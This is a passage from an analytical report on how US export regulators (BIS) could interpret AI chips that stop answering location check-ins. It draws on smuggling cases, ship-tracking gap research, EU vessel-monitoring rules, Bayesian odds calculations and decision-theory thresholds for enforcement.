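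If chips had been required to check in, BIS would have had the serial numbers of those that had not reported, instead of only a difference between two totals. It could have asked Megaspeed to present a hundred of them for inspection within a week. The list alone would not have shown whether the chips were in a Malaysian warehouse or in Shenzhen.

### What the known cases leave out

Only detected schemes are on record, which distorts both the count and the picture of how smugglers work. Epoch AI tried to correct the count by assuming that about 25 per cent of diversion is detected. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60. Before any other adjustment, 157,000 alleged chips would imply about 200,000 diverted chips at an 80 per cent detection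 rate and nearly 1.6 million at 10 per cent.

Different methods also find different smugglers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, around half of one per cent of what Company-1 bought. C4ADS could count only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and says that its findings almost certainly understate the total. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers Malaysia intercepted in October 2026 were falsely declared as electrical components, so a search like C4ADS's might have missed them.

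Court cases tend to involve large, repeated sales through a company that has compliance staff and keeps records. A business that buys 64 chips, uses 40 and sells the rest to a visiting broker is less likely to attract a federal investigation. Journalists can find dealers in China fairly easily because the dealers advertise, but a Chinese company that sets up its own front abroad does not need to advertise. The estimates also leave out diversion to countries other than China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (2026) identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong.

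### Whether a diverted chip would go silent

Buyers in China want these chips to use them, so most diverted chips probably end up running in a data centre, whereas lawful chips that go silent for good are mostly broken, stored or retired. A diverted chip in Shanghai could usually answer a location check, but the operator would have good reason to block the check because the reply might help BIS identify the company that bought the chip.

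Most chips taken to China would therefore probably be silent, but the smuggling cases do not show what share would be. Some operators would be careless. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into much larger contracts. A technician who received one of those chips might not know that it had a location check, and if the check ran automatically, the chip could report from China. If the check ran only when the registered owner started it, the chip would be silent even if nobody blocked it.

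Other diverted chips, such as those sold to an unlicensed firm in the same city, would keep sending accurate reports. The Epoch AI and CNAS estimates do not count such sales, because they cover only chips that physically entered China. Some smugglers might also get diverted chips to send false reports. So not all diverted chips would stop reporting, and the share that did would probably change as smugglers learned how the system worked.

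The cases also give some evidence of when diverted chips would stop reporting. Company-1 allegedly had its servers repacked and sent on to China, so under a check-in rule most of them would probably never have reported. BIS would therefore have more reason to suspect a large batch of chips that misses its first deadline than a single chip that stops after a year of normal replies. But a smuggler might install chips before moving them. One broker told reporters about a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker, an order Epoch AI counts as 2,400 smuggled chips. It was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. If the servers were running at a lawful site during that visit and left for China afterwards, they would have reported normally and then stopped, as broken chips do.

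## Ship tracking: what gaps in transmission have turned out to mean

Nobody has yet run location checks on exported chips for long enough to learn what it usually means when one stops reporting. Most large ships, however, have broadcast their positions for about two decades, and researchers, insurers and sanctions officials regularly have to judge why a ship has stopped.

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio device that transmits a ship's identity, position, course and speed. Its designers meant it to prevent collisions, but shore stations and satellites also pick up the signals, so anyone can follow a ship on a public website. The Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, requires certain classes of ship to keep AIS on during international voyages, with few exceptions.

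### Why signals vanish

*Detecting suspicious activities at sea* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three basic reasons for a gap in a ship's transmissions. In crowded waters, so many ships transmit at once that they saturate the system. Equipment on the ship or at the receiver may work badly. Or the crew may have switched the transmitter off.

Reception also varies with place and time. Few satellites may be overhead for several hours, and a ship that sails out of range of shore stations can drop out of the data if satellite coverage is poor where it is going. In these cases the ship is still transmitting, and nobody on board has any reason to think it is missing from the data.

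AIS takes a ship's position from a satellite-navigation receiver, which an attacker can jam with noise or fool with false signals. The AIS transmitter usually keeps working, so the ship appears with no position or in an impossible place, such as an airport. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, interference around the Strait of Hormuz affected hundreds of ships a day. A tracking service that discards impossible positions would record some of these ships as silent. A timed location check on a chip does not use satellite navigation, so this kind of jamming would not disturb it.

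### Separating deliberate gaps from technical ones

The main attempt to sort the causes is by Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*. They used AIS data from 2017 to 2019, including more than 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels, and counted a gap as suspected disabling only if it met four conditions:

- The gap lasted at least 12 hours.
- The vessel was more than 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres) from shore.
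- Satellites in that area normally received more than 10 positions a day from a vessel.
- The vessel's signals had come through at least 14 times in the 12 hours before the gap.

Each condition makes an innocent explanation less likely. Shorter gaps often occur only because few satellites are overhead. The distance limit excludes crowded coastal waters and the area where tracking switches from shore receivers to satellites. The last two conditions show that reception was good and that the transmitter had recently been working.

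The rule identified 55,368 gaps. More than 40 per cent of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one, and the gaps hid between 3.2 and 6.0 per cent of the fleet's time at sea. The lower figure includes at most two weeks of each gap.

To test the rule, Welch and colleagues compared its results with a labelled set of disabling events from exactEarth, another satellite data company. Of the gaps the rule flagged, 86 per cent were deliberate according to the labels. It also flagged 3.72 per cent of the gaps that were not deliberate. The researchers had chosen a rule that would make few such errors, even though it would miss some deliberate gaps. Their overall score for it implies that it caught only about half of the deliberate gaps in the test set.

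If the rule was as precise on the full data as on the test data, nearly 8,000 of the 55,368 gaps it flagged as deliberate had technical causes. It would be less precise in a fleet whose crews seldom switch off their transponders. The published scores imply that roughly a third of the test gaps were deliberate. If only a tenth had been, less than 60 per cent of the gaps the rule flagged would have been deliberate.

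The labels indicate only whether a crew switched off its AIS transponder, which can be lawful. Welch and colleagues could not confirm which gaps were illegal, partly because AIS rules differ by flag, region and vessel size. They looked for motives indirectly, by comparing where vessels went silent with where vessels fished.

Some of the results suggest that crews may have been hiding illegal fishing. Across the whole fleet, the best predictor of disabling was the presence of loitering refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on catch at sea and help launder illegal fish. Gaps also clustered around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing zones end. The *Oyang 77* switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside the zone.

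Other gaps were probably innocent. Tuna vessels switched off their transponders more often near areas with many pirate attacks. Off Alaska, the silent vessels were American trawlers whose crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors, and US authorities could still follow them through a separate tracking system. US-flagged vessels spent a larger share of their time silent (4.7 to 8.3 per cent) than Chinese ones did (3.0 to 5.4 per cent), so anyone who treated silence as a sign of illegal fishing would have suspected the American fleet more.

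In one case the researchers could see what happened during a gap, because the crew had switched off the vessel's AIS but left a second transmitter running on its fishing gear. The vessel met a refrigerated cargo ship and transferred its catch, as a suspicious observer would have guessed, but both ships had permission to do so.

These figures cover only the gaps that remained after filtering. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (2024) gives a better idea of how common deliberate disabling is among all gaps. Technical problems such as poor satellite coverage accounted for most of the fishing activity missing from the AIS data, while deliberate disabling accounted for 11 to 16 per cent.

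### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

What a gap usually means can also change within weeks. In July 2026, as the United States and Iran exchanged strikes, a handful of ships crossed the Strait of Hormuz in secret while visible crossings nearly stopped, according to gCaptain's *Ships Transit Hormuz in Secret as US and Iran Trade Strikes* (2026). By late August, about 80 per cent of the traffic was crossing with AIS off. The shipping analysts Kpler made that estimate, which covers two weeks and is cited in *Hormuz Oil Traffic Goes 'Dark' as US Flips Iran's Playbook* (2026), a Gulf News report republished by the ship-tracking site FleetLeaks. Hilotin's *Mid-East oil producers continue exporting on tankers* reported that the practice was continuing in September.

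One of these ships was the Greek-owned supertanker *Kiku*. FleetLeaks' *Middle Eastern Oil Producers Outmaneuver Iran with New Shipping Route* (2026) describes how the ship loaded crude in Qatar, sailed across the Gulf and switched off its AIS near Dubai on the afternoon of 31 July. It was joining a night crossing under US military escort, a month after an Iranian drone had hit it without exploding. Other tankers carried oil through the strait in the same way and then pumped it into ships waiting in the Gulf of Oman.

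A tanker that stops transmitting near Iran and later transfers its oil to another ship fits the standard description of sanctions evasion, but in August 2026 much of the lawful oil trade fit that description too. A screening system based on earlier years' data would probably have flagged hundreds of crossings that the US Navy was helping to protect.

Sharma (2026) points out in *Dark Transits in Hormuz* that a tanker is still visible to radar and satellites after it stops transmitting. For Sharma, the important question is why the crew switched off the transmitter, and whether the owner can later prove they did it for security and not to hide the ship.

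### How sanctions officials treat a gap

In May 2020, the U.S. State Department, the U.S. Coast Guard and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that administers sanctions, set out the government's general approach in *Guidance to Address Illicit Shipping and Sanctions Evasion Practices*. They wrote that disruption of AIS "may indicate potential illicit or sanctionable activities", but accepted two innocent explanations, a genuine safety concern and poor transmission.

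The guidance suggests steps for private companies and public authorities but creates no legal duties. Most of the steps begin with an inquiry. An insurer might investigate any significant gap in transmission that SOLAS does not allow. A commodity trader might check a ship's record for the past two years and write contracts that it can end after repeated AIS switch-offs. If a ship cannot account for its AIS history, a port might investigate and then refuse entry if it finds wrongdoing. An annex goes further and suggests that ports consider turning away ships with a history of improper switch-offs, whatever they were carrying.

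OFAC has since supplemented this advice with its *Sanctions Guidance for the Maritime Shipping Industry* (2024), which uses hypothetical cases. In one, a tanker has a minor collision and its owner files an insurance claim. The insurer finds long AIS gaps in the Persian Gulf, but it also has a suspect certificate of origin, reports linking the charterer to earlier Iranian shipments, and satellite images of an attempt to hide a transfer at sea. It rejects the claim based on all of this evidence together.

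OFAC's *Guidance for Shipping and Maritime Stakeholders* (2025), which updates a 2019 advisory on Iranian oil, advises that a ship that has to switch off its transponder for safety should document the circumstances and give the records to those who need them, such as the charterer and the flag registry. If a ship has long silences in high-risk waters and shows other signs of the Iranian oil trade, a company should check it more closely before doing any more business with it.

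A gap is not proof of evasion under any of this guidance. An isolated gap is a reason to ask for an explanation, at least in risky waters. If the owner cannot explain a pattern of gaps, the ship may lose its insurance, its flag or its access to a port. When OFAC sanctioned the tanker *MS Enola* in December 2024, it had much more evidence than gaps in transmission, since the ship had taken millions of barrels of Iranian oil from a tanker already under sanctions.

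Some of the checking relies on Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT), a second, non-public system that sends a ship's position to its flag state. OFAC tells registries with access to LRIT to use it to find out where a ship was during an AIS gap. The 2020 guidance is also stricter about LRIT than about AIS, suggesting that registries require notice within 24 hours if LRIT stops transmitting and investigate every case. Pirates and competitors cannot read LRIT, so a crew has much less reason to disable it.

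### When an EU fishing vessel's tracker fails

The European Union has firmer rules for a similar private system. EU fishing vessels over 12 metres long must have a device that sends their position to a government monitoring centre. Since 10 January 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2196* (2025) has set the normal reporting schedule for these devices, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025) has covered failures.

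| Situation | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Device working | A position at least every 2 hours, or every 30 minutes in and near restricted fishing areas; generally every 30 minutes everywhere from 10 July 2027 |
| Device fails at sea | The master (captain) sends positions by other means at least every 4 hours |
| Master does not send them | The master transmits at once or returns to port |
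| No data for 12 consecutive hours | The monitoring centre notifies the master or operator without delay |
| More than three such lapses in a calendar year | The flag state has the device thoroughly checked and investigates tampering |
| Vessel in port with a failed device | The vessel stays there until the authorities confirm that the device works |

The authorities may let a vessel leave port with a broken device so that the device can be repaired or replaced. In exceptional cases they may also let the vessel sail when the repair is late, but the master must keep reporting every four hours. If the master of a foreign vessel fails to report, the vessel must either send its position immediately or leave EU waters until the device works.

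These rules do not presume that a silent vessel was fishing illegally, whereas some customs and excise rules do presume wrongdoing when goods go missing. The master must keep reporting by other means, which is easy for an honest crew with a radio or satellite phone. A dishonest master could send false positions, so the monitoring centre must label manual reports in its database to distinguish them from automatic ones. Repeated failures lead to a technical examination, which might find a worn-out antenna or a cut cable.

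The EU accepts more reasons for switching off AIS than for switching off the monitoring device. According to an EU report to the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, a fishing master may switch off AIS if the crew is in imminent danger, but must report doing so and switch it back on when the danger has passed. The master may switch off the monitoring device only in port or at a landing site, after notifying the centre. When the device is switched back on, the first position it sends must be within 500 metres of the last one and inside the port area.

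### How far the comparison carries over to chips

A location check on a chip is closer to the EU device than to AIS, because the reply goes to the verifier and not to the public. Ships may switch off AIS to hide from pirates, but the owner of a data centre in Johor has no such reason to block a chip's replies. Deliberate blocking would therefore be more suspicious than an AIS switch-off, but it would be hard to prove, since an ordinary security change to a firewall can block the same traffic.

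Parts of the rule that Welch and colleagues used would work for chips. If a chip replied every day until 3 March and other chips in the same building are still replying, poor reception is an unlikely explanation. But an analyst can see from a trawler's track that it was heading for Argentina's fishing zone when it went silent, and can look for it on radar or in satellite images. A chip has no such track because it stays in one rack until somebody removes it, and satellites cannot see inside the building. A claim of broken hardware is also harder to check for a chip. The crew of a vessel with a dead transmitter can still report its position, but if a chip fails, there is only the owner's word until somebody examines the board.

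The EU device also uses satellites to record its position while it cannot transmit, and sends the record later. A location check only times live replies, so when a chip comes back online after three weeks, the check can show only its current location. The missing history probably matters little if the chip is at its registered site, because a smuggler who had sold it to a buyer in China would be unlikely to return it there.

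A silent chip is easier to investigate than a silent ship because it has a fixed address. At the *Kiku*'s speed of 13 knots, a ship that has been silent for 12 hours could be nearly 290 kilometres away in any direction. A chip in a data centre should still be in its rack or in a cupboard nearby, where an inspector can look for it. The inspector would need a register that gives the right address, and would have to test the chip or examine the board, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Visits to a random sample of silent chips would also provide a direct check on how many silences had an unlawful cause, which Welch and colleagues lacked.

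Enforcement is harder for chips than for fishing boats. A boat has to come into port to sell its catch, and the authorities can keep it there. An exported chip never has to return to BIS, so the nearest equivalent is to refuse the owner's next licence. But a chip rule can allow a longer grace period than the EU's 4 and 12 hours, because a boat can fish in a closed area and leave overnight, while a diverted chip will still be missing when an inspector arrives two weeks later.

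## Probability theory: how far silence should shift belief

Welch and colleagues' test for gaps in ship tracking would be much less reliable in a fleet whose crews rarely switch off their transmitters. Likewise, how much a missed check-in should worry BIS depends on how common diversion already was among those chips, and on how often diverted and lawful chips each miss check-ins.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

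Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 20 per cent chance of diversion means one diverted chip for every four lawful ones, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a psychology paper on how people interpret unanswered questions, give Bayes' rule in its odds form, which needs only one multiplication:

odds of diversion after silence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

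The prior odds are the odds of diversion before anyone considers the silence. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a diverted chip would be silent, divided by the probability that a lawful chip would be. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 10 makes the odds of diversion ten times higher and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The probability that a silent chip was diverted depends on both the likelihood ratio and how common diversion is. Suppose silence is 40 times as common among diverted chips as among lawful ones. If there are 49 lawful chips for every diverted one, a silent chip is still more likely to be lawful.

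### When silence is evidence at all

Absence of evidence is nearly always some evidence of absence, though often very weak. Its strength depends on how likely the missing evidence was to turn up. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) examined several probability models of the question and found that they contradict the saying, popularised by Carl Sagan, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

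Wallach adapts a model that the philosopher Elliott Sober built in 2009 for gaps in the fossil record. Let α be the chance that a search finds a trace if one exists, and q the chance that a stray trace is there even though the hypothesis is false. If a true hypothesis is certain to leave a trace, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is:

(1 − αq) / (1 − α)

Fossils are hard to find. With α and q both at 0.1, the ratio is 1.1, so failing to find one should barely shift belief. If people lived at a village site, archaeologists who dig there have a much better chance of finding broken pots. With α at 0.8, the ratio is 4.6, so finding no pots is fairly good evidence that nobody lived there.

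Historians have a harder time drawing conclusions from silence, because a record can fail to reach them in several ways. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes a 2014 model by the philosopher Timothy McGrew with three steps: a writer must notice an event, the writer must record it, and the record must survive. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, silence in the sources raises the probability that the event never happened from 50 to 79 per cent. If each has a 67 per cent chance, the probability stays below 60 per cent.

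A lawful chip's reply depends on power, software, the network and the verifier. If each of the four works 99.5 per cent of the time, about 2 per cent of lawful chips will be silent. If each works only 90 per cent of the time, 34 per cent will be silent, and the likelihood ratio is at most about 3 even if every diverted chip stops reporting. McGrew observed that an argument from silence has no upper limit on its strength. If lawful chips almost never failed to answer, one silent chip would be strong evidence of diversion.

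Sober's model fits chips less well than fossils because it assumes that the chance of finding a trace depends on the search alone. That is reasonable for fossils, which nobody is hiding, but a smuggler can decide whether a chip answers. Michael Strevens, another philosopher, objected to Sober's account that likelihoods are less objective the more they depend on side assumptions that experts may dispute. For chips, this objection applies mainly to the top half of the ratio, because any figure for how often diverted chips go silent involves a guess about what smugglers will do. A trial could, by contrast, measure how often lawful chips go silent.

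### An illustrative fleet of 10,000 chips

Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers have diverted 2 per cent of 10,000 exported chips, and that 80 per cent of diverted chips and 2 per cent of lawful chips are silent.

Of the 200 diverted chips, 160 are silent, as are 196 of the 9,800 lawful chips. BIS therefore sees 356 silent chips, of which 160, or 45 per cent, are diverted. The same result can be calculated using odds. The prior odds of diversion are 200 to 9,800, or about 0.02, and the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 2 = 40, so the new odds are about 0.82, which is equivalent to a probability of 45 per cent.

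Now suppose BIS counts only chips that stay silent for 90 days without explanation, and that 0.5 per cent of lawful chips do so. The list then has 49 lawful chips instead of 196. If all 160 diverted chips are still on it, the probability that a listed chip was diverted is 77 per cent. With a prior of 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the same silence gives a probability of only 24 per cent, because the list has 16 diverted chips and about 50 lawful ones.

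### The calculation with measured rates

Epoch AI's estimates imply that smugglers diverted between 3 and 29 per cent of the AI computing power outside the United States, with median estimates of 6 to 12 per cent.

Reliability records suggest that between 0.5 and about 7 per cent of lawful chips would be silent at any moment, though the high figure involves more guesswork. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of Delta, puts the share of machines out of service at any moment at 0.5 per cent. The high figure starts from IBM's hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, cited in *ReviveMoE*. If every such failure took a unit off the network for two weeks, up to 2.3 per cent would be off at any moment. Another 5 per cent might be spares in storage, which brings the total to about 7 per cent.

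Nobody has measured how many diverted chips would be silent, so the table keeps the illustrative 80 per cent. It gives the probability that a silent chip is diverted:

| Prior probability | 0.5% of lawful chips silent | 2% silent | 7% silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83% | 55% | 26% |
| 6% | 91% | 72% | 42% |
| 12% | 96% | 85% | 61% |
| 29% | 98% | 94% | 82% |

Most of these probabilities are high, but the priors are averages over honest buyers and front companies, and few buyers are close to the average. For a large cloud company with a prior of 0.1 per cent, the probability would be 14 per cent in the first column and 1 per cent in the last. For a buyer that BIS already thinks has a 50 per cent chance of being a front, it would be over 90 per cent in every column.

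The table also applies only to a chip with no reporting history. If a chip answered correctly last week, it was in place then, so any diversion that explains its silence must have happened since. The right comparison is then between the yearly rate at which smugglers remove installed chips and the yearly rate at which lawful chips go silent for good.

There is no estimate of the diversion rate. Suppose 0.5 per cent of chips are diverted each year and 80 per cent of those go silent. Delta replaced about 0.45 per cent of its GPUs a year. At these rates, 47 per cent of the chips that went silent for good would have been diverted, or between 29 and 67 per cent given the uncertainty in Delta's rate (roughly 0.2 to 1 per cent). If owners also retire 14 per cent of their chips each year without reporting it, the share falls below 3 per cent. If they document 95 per cent of breakdowns and retirements,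 about 36 per cent of the chips whose silence remains unexplained would have been diverted. In an ageing fleet, the share therefore depends far more on how well owners document these events than on how often chips fail.

### How long the silence has lasted

Knowing only that a chip missed a check at some point in the year is almost worthless as evidence of diversion. Suppose BIS checked every day, and each lawful machine had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being down at each check. About 84 per cent of lawful machines would miss at least one check in a year, so the likelihood ratio could not be more than 1.2, even if every diverted machine missed one too.

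The true share would be lower than 84 per cent, because failures are not spread evenly. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator for failures in AI clusters, cites earlier work in which a small proportion of servers caused most of the failures that recur on particular machines. At Delta, one GPU produced 99 per cent of one type of memory error. A server with a long record of faults is more likely than average to go silent for innocent reasons, so the likelihood ratio for its silence is lower.

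Silence that lasts for weeks is stronger evidence of diversion than a brief silence, since most lawful faults have ended by then. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI processors where returning a faulty machine to service took 55.5 hours on average at first, and about 5 hours after the operators automated the process. But in May 2022 a memory error at Delta lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it and the GPU needed a manual reset.

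The ratio changes if BIS keeps retrying the chips in the illustrative fleet that missed one check. Suppose that, of the 2 per cent of lawful chips that were silent, three-quarters have temporary faults that last another five days on average, with the same chance of ending each day. Suppose also that the rest never report again, with no explanation, and that diverted chips stay silent throughout.

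| Days after the missed check | Lawful chips still silent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 40 | 45% |
| 7 | 0.87% | 92 | 65% |
| 30 | 0.50% | 159 | 76% |
| 90 | 0.50% | 160 | 77% |

Nearly all of the increase in the probability of diversion comes in the first month of silence. By then only permanent silences remain, and further silence doesn't help distinguish a dead chip from a smuggled one, because both would stay silent. Waiting longer helps only if it gives owners time to find their records or finish slow repairs.

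The waiting time should also depend on the site. Software that runs across many computers has to detect when one of them has failed, and one common method calculates a level of suspicion that rises with the time since the computer's last signal. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* documentation describes a program that records the intervals between a computer's regular signals and calculates their mean and variance. Suspicion then rises more slowly if the network has been unreliable. A location check could similarly wait longer before treating silence as suspicious at a data centre with frequent power cuts. However, an operator planning a diversion could let chips miss checks for a few months beforehand so that the final silence looked normal.

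### When the owner does not explain

If BIS asks about a silent chip and the owner does not reply, BIS has the owner's silence to weigh as well as the chip's. In Young and colleagues' model, people tend to say nothing when the answer they would like to give is false and lying is risky. Their silence is more revealing if they know the truth and could be punished for lying. If lying carries little risk, a dishonest person lies instead of staying silent, and if the person may not know the answer, silence is weak evidence.

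Young and colleagues tested the model on 325 people in Britain, who read about a politician ignoring a question on whether a tax reform had worked. Participants drew stronger conclusions from the silence when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than from a journalist in the street. The experiment didn't test whether these conclusions were right, but the same reasoning applies to chip owners.

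In the illustrative fleet, the probability of diversion starts at 45 per cent. If a quarter of lawful owners cannot explain a silent chip, and diverters never can, a failure to explain is four times as likely from a diverter and raises the probability to 77 per cent. But if the request for an explanation goes to a reseller who sold the chip two years ago, perhaps 90 per cent of lawful recipients will have no explanation either, and the probability rises only to 48 per cent.

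Diverters may also prepare false explanations, as the false leases and dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest. If these were accepted half the time, a failure to explain would raise the probability of diversion from 45 to 62 per cent, and an accepted explanation would lower it only to 35 per cent. An explanation should therefore count for more if it is hard to fake.

### Chips that have never reported

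Young and colleagues mention Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Nobody would see it even if it existed, so the lack of sightings is no evidence either way. Similarly, a chip still in its shipping crate is silent whether or not it has been diverted, so its silence is no evidence of diversion.

Silence becomes stronger evidence of diversion as lawful buyers finish installing their chips. Suppose, again for illustration, that 95 per cent of diverted chips never report. If 90 per cent of lawful chips have yet to report a month after export, the likelihood ratio is barely above 1, and a 2 per cent prior probability of diversion hardly changes. If only 10 per cent of lawful chips have yet to report after a year, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to 16 per cent.

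That is still much weaker evidence than an established chip going silent, because construction and installation are so often delayed. A higher prior can compensate for the weaker evidence. For a suspected front like Company-1 in the Super Micro case, a year without a first check-in would raise the probability of diversion from a prior of 50 per cent to 90 per cent.

### 500 silent chips at one site

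Suppose 500 chips in one building stop reporting on the same afternoon. If BIS treated each silence as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 40, two silent chips would give a combined ratio of 1,600 and raise a 2 per cent prior to 97 per cent. For all 500, the ratio would have about 800 digits, and BIS would be almost certain of diversion even though a single power cut could explain every silence.

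Multiplying likelihood ratios is a mistake when the events share a cause. If a power failure silences two chips, the second chip's silence adds no evidence to the first's. Likewise, if a dead board misses ten checks in a row, all ten misses come from one fault and should not be counted as separate evidence.

The right calculation treats the site as a single case. It compares the chance that all 500 chips would go silent if the owner had diverted them with the chance that they would all go silent at a lawful site. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Network problems caused three, the file system two, maintenance two and a tornado one. GPU errors caused none. Some of these outages might not have stopped chips from reporting, but if each had silenced the whole site for a day, every chip would have been silent on just under 1 per cent of days. If a diverted batch has an 80 per cent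 chance of being silent, silence would then be about 85 times as likely from a diverted batch as from a lawful site. The 500 silent chips together are therefore only about twice as strong a sign of diversion as one silent chip in the illustrative fleet. The prior must also apply to the site as a whole, so it should be the chance that this owner would divert the whole batch.

The number of silent chips can help rule out separate breakdowns. If each of 5,000 chips at a site independently had a 2 per cent chance of being silent, about 100 would be silent at a time, and rarely more than 120. If 500 are silent, they have a shared cause, which might be a firewall change that affected one part of the network or a sale of the chips. If the other 4,500 are still reporting, the cause cannot be a cut cable that disconnected the whole building.

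BIS can then use time and records to tell the remaining explanations apart more easily than it could for a single chip. Outages end, and a company that scraps 500 chips has contracts, invoices and staff who remember the disposal. A lawful owner could easily lose track of one chip but is unlikely to lose track of 500, so BIS has much more reason for suspicion if nobody can explain the group's silence after three months.

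IAPS expected that regulators would probably prefer to monitor groups of chips with something in common, such as the same buyer or shipper. Monitoring chips as a group also avoids a counting error. If the probability of diversion for the 500 silent chips is 45 per cent, the expected number of diverted chips is 225, but the true number is probably either zero or 500, so a fine for 225 chips would almost certainly be wrong.

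### If diverted chips keep reporting

The examples so far mostly assume that 80 per cent of diverted chips go silent. The share would be lower if many diversions were local sales or if smugglers learned to fake replies. This table uses the illustrative fleet, with a prior of 2 per cent and 2 per cent of lawful chips silent:

| Diverted chips that go silent | Probability of diversion if silent | Probability of diversion if the chip passes |
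|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 34% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% |

Each successful check-in lowers suspicion, and lowers it most when silence would have raised it most. This is because the probabilities of diversion after silence and after a check-in, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, must average to the prior of 2 per cent. BIS therefore cannot count silence as evidence of diversion without also counting a successful check-in as evidence against it. In the bottom row, diverted and lawful chips go silent equally often, so the check provides no information.

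Unless someone has found a way to fake replies, a good reply can nearly eliminate the possibility that the chip is in China, but it does not reduce the chance that the chip was sold locally.

### Which inputs matter most

When BIS compares different buyers, differences in the prior affect the answer more than any plausible change in the other inputs. Going from a prior of 0.1 per cent for a trusted cloud company to 50 per cent for a suspected front multiplies the odds of diversion by about 1,000.

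For a single buyer, or for buyers of similar standing, the most important input is the share of lawful chips that go silent and stay unexplained. Raising that share from 0.5 to 7 per cent divides the odds that a silent chip was diverted by 14. The share may also change from month to month. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of Meta's systems, found that failures on one cluster ranged from about 2.5 to about 17.5 per 1,000 machine-days. If lawful silence also rose sevenfold, from 2 to 14 per cent, the probability of diversion in the illustrative fleet would fall from 45 to 10 per cent.

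Raising the share of diverted chips that go silent from 80 to 100 per cent would increase the odds that a silent chip was diverted by a factor of only 1.25. A fall from 80 to 20 per cent, which could happen if smugglers learned to keep their chips reporting, would divide those odds by four.

Published estimates of the prior exist, though they span a wide range. Nobody has measured how often lawful chips miss check-ins, how many of those silences owners could explain, how many diverted chips would go silent, or how often smugglers remove chips after installation. A trial at inspected sites could measure the first two, but the last two depend on what smugglers do.

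Inspectors could also estimate the final probability without any of these inputs. If they chose 100 silent chips at random and found that 30 were diverted, the share among all silent chips would probably be between 21 and 40 per cent. The 100 chips would have to come from many sites, because 100 from one building might all have gone silent for the same reason.

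## Decision theory and game theory: who should have to prove what

BIS's response to a 45 per cent chance that a silent chip is in the wrong hands should depend on how much harm each possible mistake would cause and on how owners and smugglers would react to the rule. Decision theory covers how to weigh the harms, while predicting the reactions takes game theory, the study of choices by people whose outcomes depend on one another.

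### The threshold for acting

BIS can go wrong in two ways. It can treat a lawful chip as diverted, at a cost of A, or treat a diverted chip as lawful, at a cost of M. If p is the probability of diversion, an accusation is wrong with probability 1 − p, so accusing costs (1 − p) × A on average. Doing nothing costs p × M on average. Accusing is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

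p > A / (A + M)

If a wrong accusation does 1 unit of harm and a missed diversion does 3, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so BIS would not have to estimate either in dollars.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed the same rule for trials and argued that it accounts for several features of criminal justice. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which matches the usual civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

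With a threshold of 25 per cent, three out of four accusations against chips right at the threshold would be wrong. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, considers any threshold below one half a defect in a theory of criminal verdicts, because a judge would then convict people who are probably innocent. Günther avoids this by counting only the injustice of wrong verdicts. Every wrong verdict is unjust, but a wrongful conviction also inflicts an undeserved punishment, so it is always worse than a wrongful acquittal and the threshold always exceeds one half. Günther deliberately leaves out deterrence, which is much of the reason for export controls. But a fine for diversion is close to a finding of guilt, and the objection to fining a company that is probably innocent still has force.

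It has less force for other decisions. Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, describe a Vermont police department that reinstated an officer as soon as a jury acquitted him of sexual harassment, although four other witnesses, whom the jury never heard, were ready to give similar accounts. The department had applied the criminal courts' standard to a decision about employment. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that where nobody faces prison, a probability well below one half can sometimes justify an adverse decision. Refusing a company its next export licence is arguably such a decision.

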